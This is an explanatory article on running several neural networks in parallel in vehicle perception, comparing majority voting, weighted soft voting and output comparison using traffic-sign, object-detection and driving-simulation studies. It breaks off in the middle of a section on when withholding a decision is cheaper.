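# Running Several Neural Networks in Parallel to Catch Perception Errors, and Why a Correct Decision Cannot Be Guaranteed

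## What it means to run several networks in parallel

A perception system turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of the surroundings of a car, train or robot. Neural networks now do much of this work, but they sometimes make mistakes. One way to catch these mistakes is to run several networks on the same task at the same time and derive one output from theirs. Engineers call this an N-version system, where N is the number of networks. Each network is called a variant, and a component called the voter derives the single output or, in some cases, produces none.

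Suppose a car passes a speed limit sign and three variants read it as 50, 50 and 80. A majority voter outputs 50. If the sign shows 50, the third variant's mistake has no effect on the car. A voter can also work as a comparer, which outputs a reading only when all the variants agree. On 50, 50 and 80 it withholds the decision, and the car needs a fallback, such as using the next camera frame, slowing down or stopping. Now suppose the sign shows 80. Two variants are wrong on the same input, which makes this a shared error. The majority voter outputs the wrong limit, while the comparer still withholds the decision. If all three variants had read 50, the comparer would also have output the wrong limit.

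*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) shows a 20 speed limit sign that image classifiers often mistake for a 70 sign, which could make a car drive well over the limit. It also shows a school crossing sign that classifiers mistake for a cycle crossing sign. This error matters less because either sign alerts the driver.

An N-version system resembles what machine learning researchers call an ensemble. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. Ensemble learning combines several learners to build a better model, whereas an N-version system treats finished networks as black boxes and combines their outputs while the system is running.

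### What a network outputs

The simplest perception network is a classifier, which assigns one class, such as "speed limit 50", to a whole image. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns the box a class. A segmentation network labels every pixel with a class such as road, pavement or person.

Under the majority rule in Gao and colleagues' work, a class wins if more than half of the variants choose it. Otherwise there is no output, as when three variants read 30, 50 and 80. Classifiers usually also give a probability for each class, so a voter can add up the probabilities instead, which is known as soft voting. The two methods can produce different results. Suppose two variants each give 50 a probability of 0.55 and 80 a probability of 0.45, while the third gives them 0.05 and 0.95. Then 50 wins the count by two to one, but 80 wins the sum by 1.85 to 1.15. Soft voting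 uses more information, though Gao and colleagues warn that a high probability does not always go with a correct answer.

Combining boxes takes more work, because two detectors rarely draw exactly the same box and may disagree on how many objects there are. A detector can report an object that is not there, give a real object the wrong class, or miss it. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes a procedure that pools the boxes from all the variants and groups those that have the same class and overlap enough. Overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The voter then applies one of three rules: the affirmative rule keeps every group, the consensus rule keeps a group if at least half of the variants contributed to it, and the unanimous rule keeps it only if all of them did. The affirmative rule makes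 the system miss fewer objects but report more that are not there, and the unanimous rule has the opposite effect. With two detectors, the consensus rule keeps every group, because one detector is already half. For a segmentation network, the voter can treat each pixel as a separate classification.

### Why a trained network has an error rate

Programmers write conventional software from a specification, and they can fix a bug by correcting the code where it departs from that specification. A neural network's errors have no such location, because its behaviour depends on weights, numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Machida points out in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* that these errors come mainly from the training algorithm and the examples.

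Some error nearly always remains after training because, as *Combining diverse neural nets* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 1997) explains, many different functions fit the same finite set of examples. Training finds one of them, which will usually differ from the correct function somewhere outside the examples. Engineers can measure how often it does so on a test set not used in training. The paper's networks, which diagnosed faults in a ship's diesel engine from simulated cylinder pressure, got an average of 98.33% of 314 test cases right. The best got 99.4% and the worst 96.8%.

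Such a count gives an error rate but doesn't identify which inputs will cause errors on the road. Formal verification, an attempt to prove mathematically that a network behaves correctly over a whole range of inputs, could in principle do better. *Synergistic Simplex* describes the available techniques as requiring heavy computation and unable to scale to the large networks in modern autonomous systems.

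The design in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs a neural network with a separate safety layer that engineers can verify, and it tolerates the network's faults while the system runs.

A network with fixed weights gives the same output every time it receives the same input. Machida defines the error probability over inputs as p = |E| / |S|, where S is the set of all inputs that the system may meet and E is the subset on which the network is wrong. An error rate of 5% means that one input in twenty falls in E, and the network will be wrong on that input every time it runs. Running three copies of one network on the same image gives no benefit because they have the same E, so the variants have to differ.

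### What can differ between variants

Starting weights are the easiest thing to vary. They are set randomly, and two training runs that start with different weights also end with different weights. The resulting networks can still make the same mistakes. Sharkey and Sharkey reported that networks that had learned the same data from different starting weights showed the same pattern of errors. Those were small networks from the 1990s, and the result may not hold for today's much larger ones.

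The Sharkeys put more trust in varying the training data, especially by taking it from different sensors. For the ship's engine, one network can learn from cylinder pressure and another from cylinder temperature. Splitting a single data set is less attractive because each network then learns from fewer examples and is likely to make more errors.

The networks can also differ in architecture, the arrangement of their layers and connections. Gao and colleagues combine three image classifiers with different architectures: AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. Machida adds that the developers and the programming language can differ too.

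Variants can also receive different inputs. For example, two cameras can photograph the same sign from different angles. A network that fails on one image may succeed on the other, so even a single network can serve as two variants. In Machida's example, a network misreads 20% of images, and when it misreads one image, it has a 40% chance of misreading the second. Both readings are therefore wrong in 8% of cases. This is the system's lowest possible error rate, because when the two readings differ, the system still has to determine which is right.

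Finally, the same network can run on separate hardware. This protects against a failing chip or a flipped bit in memory, but not against errors in what the network has learned. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) cites "Auto-Healer", a design by Suvizi and colleagues that duplicates the network's computation on reconfigurable chips and recovers from hardware errors with almost no added delay. Parallel redundancy commonly requires extra computing power and extra work to keep the parallel parts synchronized.

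### Masking an error and detecting it

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) lists four means of making a system dependable: preventing faults, removing them, forecasting them and tolerating them. An N-version system is a form of fault tolerance. Its designers accept that variants will err and build the system to mask or detect the errors.

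Masking means that the system produces the correct output despite an error, as when two readings of 50 outvote one of 80. Detection means only that the system registers an error. Two variants are enough for detection but not for masking. If one reads 50 and the other 80, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. A third variant makes masking possible, assuming that one variant failing alone is more likely than two failing in the same way.

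Wen and colleagues build both into one voter. When three variants are working, the voter needs two equal or similar readings. When only two are working, they must agree, or the voter skips the decision. When only one is left, the voter accepts its reading unchecked. Safety-critical systems usually limit consecutive skips, since a moving car cannot wait indefinitely for a speed limit.

Two measures mark out what a voter can achieve with a given set of variants. Coverage of errors is the share of cases in which at least one variant is right, and certainty is the share in which all of them are. With E₁ to Eₙ as the sets of inputs on which the n variants err:

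coverage = 1 − |E₁ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ| / |S|

certainty = 1 − |E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ| / |S|

A voter that selects among the variants' outputs cannot be right more often than the coverage, because on the remaining inputs it has no right answer to select. If a voter always returns the unanimous output when there is one, it is right at least as often as the certainty. Nagao and Machida extend both measures to boxes by counting each object separately. In their example, two detectors process a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, so the coverage is two thirds and the certainty is one third. Counting whole images instead would give zero for both, since neither detector got the entire picture right.

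The Sharkeys grade sets of networks in a similar way. In the best sets, no two networks fail on the same test input, so a majority of three is always right. With five or more networks, the majority can still be right when two fail on the same input. In weaker sets, the majority is sometimes wrong, but at least one network always has the correct answer, and a more elaborate voter might recover it. In the weakest sets, some inputs make every network fail, and no voter can recover the correct answer for them.

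### The arithmetic of independent errors

Suppose that each of three variants is wrong with probability p, and that the errors are independent, so that one variant's failure on an input makes another's neither more nor less likely. A majority vote fails when at least two variants are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three ways to choose the pair, and all three are wrong with probability p³. The sum is

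3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 5% this gives 0.0075 − 0.00025 = 0.00725, or 0.725%, about a seventh of the single network's error rate. For small p the first term dominates, so halving p cuts the failure rate to roughly a quarter. Failures include cases where two variants are wrong in different ways and the voter gives no output, so with many possible classes the share of wrong outputs is lower.

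The general formula covers a voter that needs at least k correct variants out of n:

P(correct output) = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i variants out of n. For a majority vote with an odd n, k is (n + 1)/2. The formula gives these probabilities that the majority is not correct:

| Error rate of one variant | 3 variants | 5 variants | 7 variants |
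|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.725% | 0.116% | 0.019% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |

The last row follows from the vote's error minus the single variant's, 3p² − 2p³ − p, which factors into p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half and positive when it is above. Above one half, the vote therefore errs more often than a single variant, and adding variants raises its error further. A network with a low average error rate can still have a high rate on some inputs. For example, a network that errs on 5% of all signs may well err on most signs under snow.

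At an error probability of p = 5% per variant, comparing two variants lets through fewer wrong outputs than voting among three, but it withholds nearly one decision in ten. Both variants are right in 90.25% of cases, exactly one is wrong in 9.5%, and both are wrong in 0.25%.

All these figures depend on the variants' errors being independent, which Wen and colleagues consider unlikely. The usual measure of dependence is the error correlation, ρ, which is the Pearson correlation between the events "variant 1 is wrong" and "variant 2 is wrong". It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide.

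### Redundancy before neural networks

Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace the use of dissimilar computations to detect errors back to Dionysius Lardner's analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers in the early nineteenth century.

The mathematics of voting came with electronic computers. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, proposed feeding the same information into several identical machines and taking the majority's result as true. The voter, which he called a majority organ, could itself fail, with probability ε. If each of its three inputs is independently wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability at most

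ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

For η = 5% and a voter that fails once in a thousand times (ε = 0.1%), the error rate is 0.82%, compared with 0.725% for a perfect voter. Once ε reaches one sixth, repeated voting drives the error towards one half, whatever it was at the start. Wen and colleagues assume a voter that does not fail, because they consider it simple enough to implement in formally verified software or in hardware. Von Neumann's method also roughly tripled the number of parts for every further step in the machine's longest chain of operations, so he judged it impractical and went on to a scheme with large bundles of parallel lines.

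Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out a version for space and military computers that nobody could repair during operation. They wrote the same formula in terms of reliability. If one module works with probability R, a system of three modules and a perfect voter works with probability 3R² − 2R³. Their example was a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure. The probability that it lasts that long is 0.37. Tripling the whole machine would lower this to about 0.31, because 0.37 is below one half. Dividing the machine into 60 modules and tripling each would raise it to 0.95, because each module is far more reliable than the whole. They concluded that redundancy amplifies existing reliability. NASA later described triple modular redundancy with majority voting as a popular scheme.

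Running identical copies of a system protects against hardware failures, because physical parts break at different times, but not against a design mistake, which every copy contains. In the 1970s Avižienis and Chen addressed this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the computer selects a result by voting. An error in the specification still reaches every program. Hansen and Salamon combined neural networks in 1990, and Sharkey and Sharkey later applied the reasoning behind N-version programming to them, noting that retraining a network costs far less than hiring another team of programmers.

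### Four views

Engineers disagree on how to use this arithmetic. Some would have the networks vote, because a vehicle needs a usable output at every moment and a majority supplies one. Others would compare the outputs and withhold the decision when they disagree, because a missing answer is often safer than a wrong one. Still others would put the computing power and training data into a single better network rather than divide them among several. Another proposal is to use different sensors, such as a camera with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so that the variants do not all depend on the same image.

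The choice of design depends largely on how often different networks make mistakes at the same time, and on whether a hardware fault or deliberate attack affects one network or all of them. No design can eliminate every error. When snow completely covers a sign, for example, the image does not show the speed limit, so even the best possible decision rule will sometimes be wrong. Every design also raises the question of whether anyone can show, before the vehicle enters service, that the residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures) is low enough.

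## The case for majority voting

Engineers who favour voting assume that no single network will ever be fully correct. If several networks learn the same task, each will make its own errors, and when one is wrong, the others may be right and outvote it. Hansen and Salamon made this argument for neural networks in 1990. They expected networks with different random starting weights to err on different inputs, so the group would be wrong less often than its members.

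Partridge and Yates (1996), in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, turned the argument into a design method. They treated errors as inevitable and tried to organise them to minimise their effect on the combined output. That effect depends heavily on how the errors overlap. Suppose that three variants are each wrong on 20% of inputs. If no two are ever wrong on the same input, a majority vote is always right. If errors always occur in exactly two variants at once, the vote is wrong on 30% of inputs, which is worse than using a single variant. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong on 10.4% of inputs.

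To get a good arrangement, Partridge and Yates train many more networks than they need and then choose a subset. Engineers often train several networks anyway, because the result depends heavily on the starting conditions, but they usually keep only the one with the best test score.

### Choosing networks that fail differently

Partridge and Yates (1997), in *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, tried the method on letter recognition. They used 20,000 distorted images of the letters A to Z in 20 fonts, with 16 numbers describing the strokes in each image. They used 16,000 images for development and the other 4,000 for testing. From a pool of 132 networks, they picked three sets of nine, using a different measure of diversity for each set. One measure is 1 when no two networks fail on the same image, and 0 when all nine fail on exactly the same images. Another measures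 how often the networks that fail on an image give the same wrong letter. The third combines the two.

In the first result, majority voting did worse than the best single network. That network, which was in all three sets, recognised 88.6% of the test images. A strict majority vote, which needs at least five of the nine networks to be right, was correct on only 82% to 86%. Partridge and Yates attributed this to weak members, the worst of which recognised little more than a third of the images.

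The nine networks did much better with other voters. When networks are wrong in different ways, the right letter can get the most votes without a majority. If four networks read an E and the other five read F, B, R, K and L, E has the most votes. Plurality voting, which picks the letter with the most votes, was right in 89% to 91% of cases. Adding up the networks' raw outputs for each letter raised this to about 93%, and giving each network a learned weight raised it to between 94% and 95%. For one of the sets, changing the voter alone raised the score from about 82% to about 94%.

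Part of the gap between strict majority and plurality voting comes from the scoring, because Partridge and Yates counted a missing majority as a failure, just like a wrong letter. In a car, a missing majority differs from a wrong answer because it can trigger a fallback. Plurality voting produces more correct outputs, but it can also output a wrong answer that only a minority of the variants support.

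### Varying the networks and the images

Machida applied this thinking in 2019 to safety-critical systems such as cars. He describes differences between networks and differences between images with two quantities. The first, α, measures how far the errors of two networks overlap when both receive the same image:

α = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / min(|E₁|, |E₂|)

The second, β, is the probability that a network misreads a second image of a scene, given that it misread the first. Let f₁ and f₂ be the error rates of the two networks, with f₁ no larger than f₂. The probability that both readings are wrong is then

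- αf₁ for two networks that share one image,
- βf₁ for one network that processes two images,
- f₁ × [αβ + (1 − β)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁)] for two networks that each process their own image.

The last formula adds the probabilities of two cases in which the second network misreads the second image. In the first case, the first network would have misread that image too. In the second, it would have read it correctly. With error rates of 20%, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the three results are 10%, 8% and 5.5%. Fully independent errors would give 4%, so varying both the network and the image comes fairly close to independence.

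A pair of variants cannot reach these rates by itself, since it can only detect a disagreement. For a majority of three, whatever the pattern of errors, the probability that at least two variants are wrong is

P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃,

where P₁₂ is the probability that variants 1 and 2 are both wrong, and P₁₂₃ the probability that all three are. The subtraction is necessary because an input that defeats all three variants appears in all three pairs. If each pair fails together on 10% of inputs, as with the shared image above, the vote fails on somewhere between 10% and 30% of them. If each pair fails together on 5.5%, the range is 5.5% to 16.5%, which is below the single network's 20% in every case.

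### From counting votes to weighing them

A majority vote treats a poor network and a good one alike. Weighted voting gives variant i a weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and selects the class with the largest total weight behind it. Weighted soft voting applies the weights to probabilities instead. If gᵢⱼ is the probability that variant i gives to class j, the voter selects the class with the largest value of

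w₁g₁ⱼ + w₂g₂ⱼ + … + wₙgₙⱼ.

Soft voting can select a class that no variant ranked first. Suppose one variant gives 50 a probability of 0.5, 60 a probability of 0.4 and 80 a probability of 0.1, while another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The sums are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the voter outputs 60. This can produce a correct answer that counting the variants' first choices would have missed, but it can also produce a new mistake.

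Some outputs are numbers rather than classes. Two networks that predict a steering angle will almost never give exactly the same one, so there are no identical votes to count. Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues, in *Model Fusion*, took three steering networks from a self-driving car challenge run by the online school Udacity and averaged their angles θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ with weights based on past performance:

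θ = (θ₁/ε₁ + θ₂/ε₂ + θ₃/ε₃) / (1/ε₁ + 1/ε₂ + 1/ε₃)

Here ε is a network's root mean square error on earlier data, a measure of its typical error that counts large errors more heavily. A network with half the error of another gets twice the weight.

However, a bad reading still distorts an average. With equal weights, angles of 2°, 3° and 40° average to 15°, which is far from all three. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the angles in pairs before averaging. If two agree within a set tolerance and the third does not, the voter drops the third. If no two agree, it reports a double error. The tolerances are based on each network's largest past deviation from the correct angle.

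Wu and colleagues tested the system on road images with simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in brightness and contrast. One network did badly in snow and another in fog, while the third was steady throughout. The combined system's root mean square error was 40% below the average of the three networks. It also outperformed the steady network, which is a more demanding comparison, but the 40% figure does not apply to that comparison. They describe the results as preliminary.

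### Weights based on the danger of each confusion

Gao and colleagues give each confusion between traffic signs a severity level, because some are more dangerous than others. Level 0 means no safety risk, level 1 a minor effect that is unlikely to cause an accident, and level 2 a possible serious accident. The level depends on the direction of the mistake, so reading a 60 limit as "go right" is level 1, while the reverse is level 0. These are the researchers' own judgements, and some are open to dispute, such as rating the misreading of a stop sign as a general danger sign at level 0.

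The levels count as 0, 1 and 10 points. A network's risk score is its total points divided by the number of test images, and its safety score is 1 / (1 + risk score). AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, made 45 severe and 155 minor errors on 6,315 images. Its risk score was therefore (450 + 155) / 6,315, or 0.096, and its safety score was 91.3%. Each network's weight in the vote is inversely proportional to its risk score.

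Gao and colleagues trained all three networks on the same images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection with 43 kinds of sign. They divided its 12,630 test images in half and used one half to set each network's weight and the other to evaluate the system. The weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

EfficientNetB0's weight of 0.573 is more than half the total, so it decides every weighted count of votes, regardless of how the other two networks vote. Weighted soft voting gives them some influence. For example, if EfficientNetB0 gives a probability of 0.55 to a speed limit of 50 and 0.45 to 80, and the other two both give 80 a probability of 0.9, then 80 wins by about 0.64 to 0.36.

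For the attack tests described below, Gao and colleagues divided the images again at random, which gives a second set of results on unaltered images:

| Output from | Accuracy, first split | Severe errors | Minor errors | Accuracy, second split | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 98.16% | 16 | 25 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 | 97.89% | 16 | 60 |
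| Soft vote | 98.32% | 14 | 47 | 98.34% | 15 | 52 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 98.35% | 14 | 28 |

The plain majority vote was slightly less accurate than EfficientNetB0 alone in both splits, perhaps partly because the system used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed. Weighted soft voting did slightly better than EfficientNetB0. In the first split, it got about 17 more images right and made six fewer severe errors. In the second, it made two fewer severe errors and three more minor ones. Differences this small could easily change with another set of test images.

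The researchers also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to set the weights from the same tables of errors and severities. It spread them more evenly, at 0.419, 0.375 and 0.206. With soft voting, these weights gave the highest accuracy in the first split, 98.50%. But the system made 13 severe and 42 minor errors, so it was not the safest by the researchers' own measure.

A single weight per network accounts for danger only crudely, because a network that is excellent on speed limits and poor on warning signs has the same influence on both. The voter also ignores severity when it chooses between two signs, so it will output a limit of 80 instead of 30 if the weighted sum for 80 is even slightly higher.

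### Traffic signs under attack

An attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person hardly notices and still make a network misread it. Gao and colleagues altered images with two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method changes all the pixels in one step, in the direction that most increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps (ten in these tests) and recalculates the direction each time. The researchers used limits of 0.03 and 0.05 on how much any pixel could change (ε).

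The one-step attack did little harm. On the German signs, even the stronger version lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy only from 98.16% to 96.77%, and the weighted soft vote's from 98.35% to 98.13%. Projected gradient descent did far more harm. The next table gives the results at ε = 0.03 for the German signs and for ArTS, a collection of Arabic traffic signs.

| Output from | German signs, accuracy | Severe errors | Arabic signs, accuracy | Severe errors |
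|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 46.90% | 539 | 82.11% | 69 |
| VGG16 alone | 56.77% | 195 | 90.24% | 26 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 55.47% | 118 | 92.14% | 40 |
| Majority vote | 61.74% | 338 | 90.98% | 43 |
| Soft vote | 61.85% | 66 | 92.10% | 38 |
| Weighted soft vote | 62.20% | 48 | 93.07% | 15 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that voting makes the system markedly more robust, but they base this on a comparison with AlexNet, the weakest network. Voting has a smaller advantage over the better networks, and plain majority voting was less accurate than EfficientNetB0 on the Arabic signs. It also made almost three times as many severe errors as EfficientNetB0 on the German signs. Part of the reason may be that it uses AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagree, which happens more often under attack. The strongest result in favour of weighted soft voting is that it had the fewest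 severe errors on both sets of signs.

Even this comparison is uncertain. On unaltered images, the weighted vote matches EfficientNetB0 exactly, as it must when that network holds more than half the weight. The two should also match under attack, but on the German signs the weighted vote scores 60.74% and EfficientNetB0 scores 55.47%. This is most likely because the single networks and the combined system were tested on different altered images. If so, some of the apparent gain from voting may come from easier images. Either way, a system that misreads more than a third of the German signs would not be safe to drive with.

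### Voting on boxes

A majority vote can decide pixel by pixel where an image shows, for example, rail track. If the networks output boxes instead, the voter must first match the boxes that mark the same object. Nagao and Machida require an overlap of at least 0.5 for a match, where overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes set 3 units apart horizontally share an area of 70 and cover 130, so their overlap is 0.54 and they match. At 4 units apart, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43, and the voter treats them as two objects.

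If two of four detectors find a cyclist, the affirmative and consensus rules keep the box and the unanimous rule drops it. If a fifth detector also misses the cyclist, the consensus rule drops the box too, because it requires at least half of the detectors to agree, which now means three.

Nagao and Machida define coverage and certainty so that neither depends on the rule. For an image x, let O(x) contain every real object and every false box that any detector reported. Let Eᵢ(x) contain the errors of detector i, which are the objects it missed and the false boxes it drew. Then

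coverage = 1 − average over all images of |E₁(x) ∩ … ∩ Eₙ(x)| / |O(x)|

certainty = 1 − average over all images of |E₁(x) ∪ … ∪ Eₙ(x)| / |O(x)|

A false box that only one detector drew lowers the certainty but not the coverage, because the other detectors correctly left that spot empty.

As with classifiers, coverage is the upper limit on the system's reliability and certainty is the lower limit. A better rule could gain up to the difference between them. Nagao and Machida state these limits for any voting strategy, but the upper limit holds only for voters that keep or drop the detectors' boxes without changing them. Suppose one detector draws a box 4 units too far left and another draws it 4 units too far right. Both miss the 0.5 threshold, but a voter that averages their positions puts the box exactly on the object. Soft voting can similarly exceed the coverage of a set of classifiers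 by selecting a class that none of them ranked first.

### Testing one to five detectors

Nagao and Machida tested the three rules on 2,000 images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that supplies the correct boxes automatically. They started with one detector, YOLOv8n, and added RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD in that order.

They scored the combined output by mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure for detectors. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and accepting boxes with lower scores usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean over all classes, with 1 being a perfect score.

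| Measure | 1 detector | 2 detectors | 3 detectors | 4 detectors | 5 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.806 | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Certainty | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| mAP, affirmative rule | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.563 |
| mAP, consensus rule | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.609 | 0.559 |
| mAP, unanimous rule | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.481 | 0.493 | 0.410 |

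Coverage rises with each added detector, but the second adds almost ten points and the fifth less than one. Certainty falls because each new detector can be wrong where all the others were right. With more detectors, the voter has more correct results to choose from, but all the detectors agree on fewer of them.

Measured by mAP, the three rules use little of this potential. RetinaNet alone scores 0.588. The consensus rule beats it only with four detectors, scoring 0.609, and drops to 0.559 with five. The fifth detector, SSD, is the weakest, with an mAP of 0.427 on its own, and adding it also raises the number of detectors that must agree from two to three. The consensus rule's best result therefore doesn't support majority voting in the strict sense, because it required only two of the four detectors to agree.

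Nagao and Machida then added two detectors from the YOLO family and tested all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three. With three detectors, the consensus rule is an ordinary majority vote. The best group reached 0.571 under this rule, so none of the 35 groups did as well as RetinaNet alone. The best score under the affirmative rule was slightly higher, at 0.593. These results count against plain majority voting on boxes, at least when mAP is the measure. A safety engineer might still accept a lower mAP in return for fewer missed pedestrians, because mAP does not account for how near or how vulnerable an object is.

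The larger test also supports choosing detectors for their differences. Three YOLO detectors together had a coverage of 0.869, less than the 0.929 of two detectors with different architectures, FCOS and SSD. Adding RT-DETR to that pair raised the coverage to 0.947. Nagao and Machida recommend adding the detector that has the lowest certainty when paired with each existing one, since this indicates that it behaves differently from both. But low certainty can also mean that the new detector is bad. FCOS, SSD and RT-DETR had the highest coverage of any group of three, but their majority vote scored only 0.557.

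Across the 35 groups, the correlation between coverage and mAP was 0.72 under the affirmative rule, 0.61 under the consensus rule and 0.41 under the unanimous rule. Certainty had a correlation of 0.47 with mAP under the unanimous rule and almost none under the other two. Nagao and Machida therefore suggest the affirmative or consensus rule for detectors with high coverage, and the unanimous rule for those with high certainty.

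### Shifted cameras

Running one detector on several cameras avoids training more networks. Nagao and Machida placed five cameras side by side on the simulated car, 30 cm apart, and ran YOLOv8n on all of them. As the number of cameras increased from one to five, coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903 and certainty fell to 0.687. The mAP fell from 0.522 for the centre camera alone to 0.387 with five cameras under the affirmative rule, 0.374 under the consensus rule and 0.308 under the unanimous rule.

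The scoring explains much of this decline. Nagao and Machida used the objects visible from the centre camera as the correct answer for all five. From 60 cm to one side, a nearby car appears in a different part of the image, so a box that fits the car there may not overlap enough with the correct one. The outermost cameras scored only 0.206 and 0.243 on their own. The test shows that pooling unconverted boxes from different viewpoints does not work, but it did not measure how well voting would do if the system first converted all the boxes to a common view.

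### Driving with a majority vote

A detection score does not show whether a car will crash, so Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, let the combined output of several detectors control a simulated car in CARLA as it followed other traffic along a single lane. They used the small, medium and large versions of the detector YOLOv5. To imitate a hardware fault or an attack on the system's memory, they replaced weights in a randomly chosen layer with random values, which made a detector draw many false boxes.

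With three detectors, two had to report the same class and boxes with an overlap above 0.8. This is a strict test, since two boxes 10 units wide fail it if one is shifted 2 units sideways. With two detectors, both had to agree. If too few detectors agreed, the voter gave no output and the car kept its current speed and acceleration.

| Detectors in use | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 of 10 |
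| One faulty | 9 of 10 |
| Two healthy | 0 of 10 |
| One healthy, one faulty | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Two faulty | 9 of 10 |
| Three healthy | 0 of 10 |
| Two healthy, one faulty | 0 of 10 |
| One healthy, two faulty | 5 or 7 of 10 |
| Three faulty | 8 of 10 |

Where the table gives two numbers, Wen and colleagues tested two different combinations of detectors.

The results support the case for voting, since two healthy detectors outvoted a faulty one in every run. They also show why some engineers want three variants rather than two. When a healthy and a faulty detector disagreed, the car received no new information and could drive into the vehicle ahead. In the runs that ended this way, the first collision came at around frame 65 on average, earlier than with a faulty detector alone (between frames 89 and 119). A car that braked when its detectors disagreed might have avoided these crashes, so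 they are stronger evidence against continuing as before than against comparing two outputs.

With two of the three detectors faulty, the first collision came much later, at around frame 270 in one combination and 335 in the other. Wen and colleagues suggest that this delay could give a car time to take evasive action.

The study covers one short route on one map, with ten runs per combination. The faults also favoured voting, because random changes to two networks are unlikely to produce the same false box in the same place. The healthy detectors never caused a collision even on their own, so the simulation could not show whether voting prevents crashes caused by the ordinary mistakes of well-functioning networks.

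## The case for comparing outputs and withholding the decision

Some engineers would rather compare outputs than vote on them, because they think redundancy is better for detecting errors than for correcting them. In the driving simulation, comparing a working detector with a faulty one exposed the fault, but the car often crashed only because it kept driving as before.

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) call a classifier that is always correct an unrealistic goal. They prefer one that withholds most of its wrong outputs, because the surrounding system can handle a missing output more easily than a wrong one.

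### Two variants against three

If each variant errs independently on 5% of inputs, a majority vote of three can be wrong almost three times as often as a comparer with two variants. This is because three variants form three pairs, and any pair that errs together can win the vote. The table shows the wrong outputs of each rule and the decisions it withholds.

| Rule | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs, at most | Withheld, at least |
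|---|---|---|---|
| One variant | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Two variants must agree | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| Majority of three | 99.275% | 0.725% | 0% |
| Three variants must agree | 85.74% | 0.0125% | 14.25% |

The wrong outputs in the table are upper limits because a comparer misses an error only if both variants give the same wrong answer. If a sign shows 50 and the variants read 30 and 80, both are wrong, but the comparer withholds the decision because they disagree. The German traffic sign collection has 43 kinds of sign, so each image has 42 possible wrong answers. If variants picked among these at random, two wrong readings would match one time in 42, and only 0.006% of outputs would be wrong.

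Real networks confuse signs that look alike, so their wrong answers match far more often. If each variant made 80% of its mistakes on a sign by mistaking it for the same look-alike, the wrong answers would match in at least 64% of the cases where both variants were wrong, and at least 0.16% of outputs would be wrong. With only two possible answers, such as track or no track, two wrong variants always agree. A comparer also cannot detect the error when all variants confidently give the same wrong answer.

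Requiring three variants to agree cuts wrong outputs to a twentieth of the two-variant figure and raises withheld decisions by half. *PolygraphMR* (Latifi, Zamirai and Mahlke, 2020) applied redundancy to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Wen and colleagues cite it as an example of a rule that requires all three variants to agree, and as one of the experiments in which running several networks improved reliability.

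### When withholding costs less than deciding

The table does not show which rule is best, because that depends on how much worse a wrong output is than a missing one. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a recognition system should withhold its answer. Suppose that a correct output costs nothing, a wrong output costs W and a withheld decision costs R. If the most likely answer is right with probability P, giving it costs (1 − P)W on average, while withholding it costs R. Withholding is cheaper when

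P < 1 − R/W.

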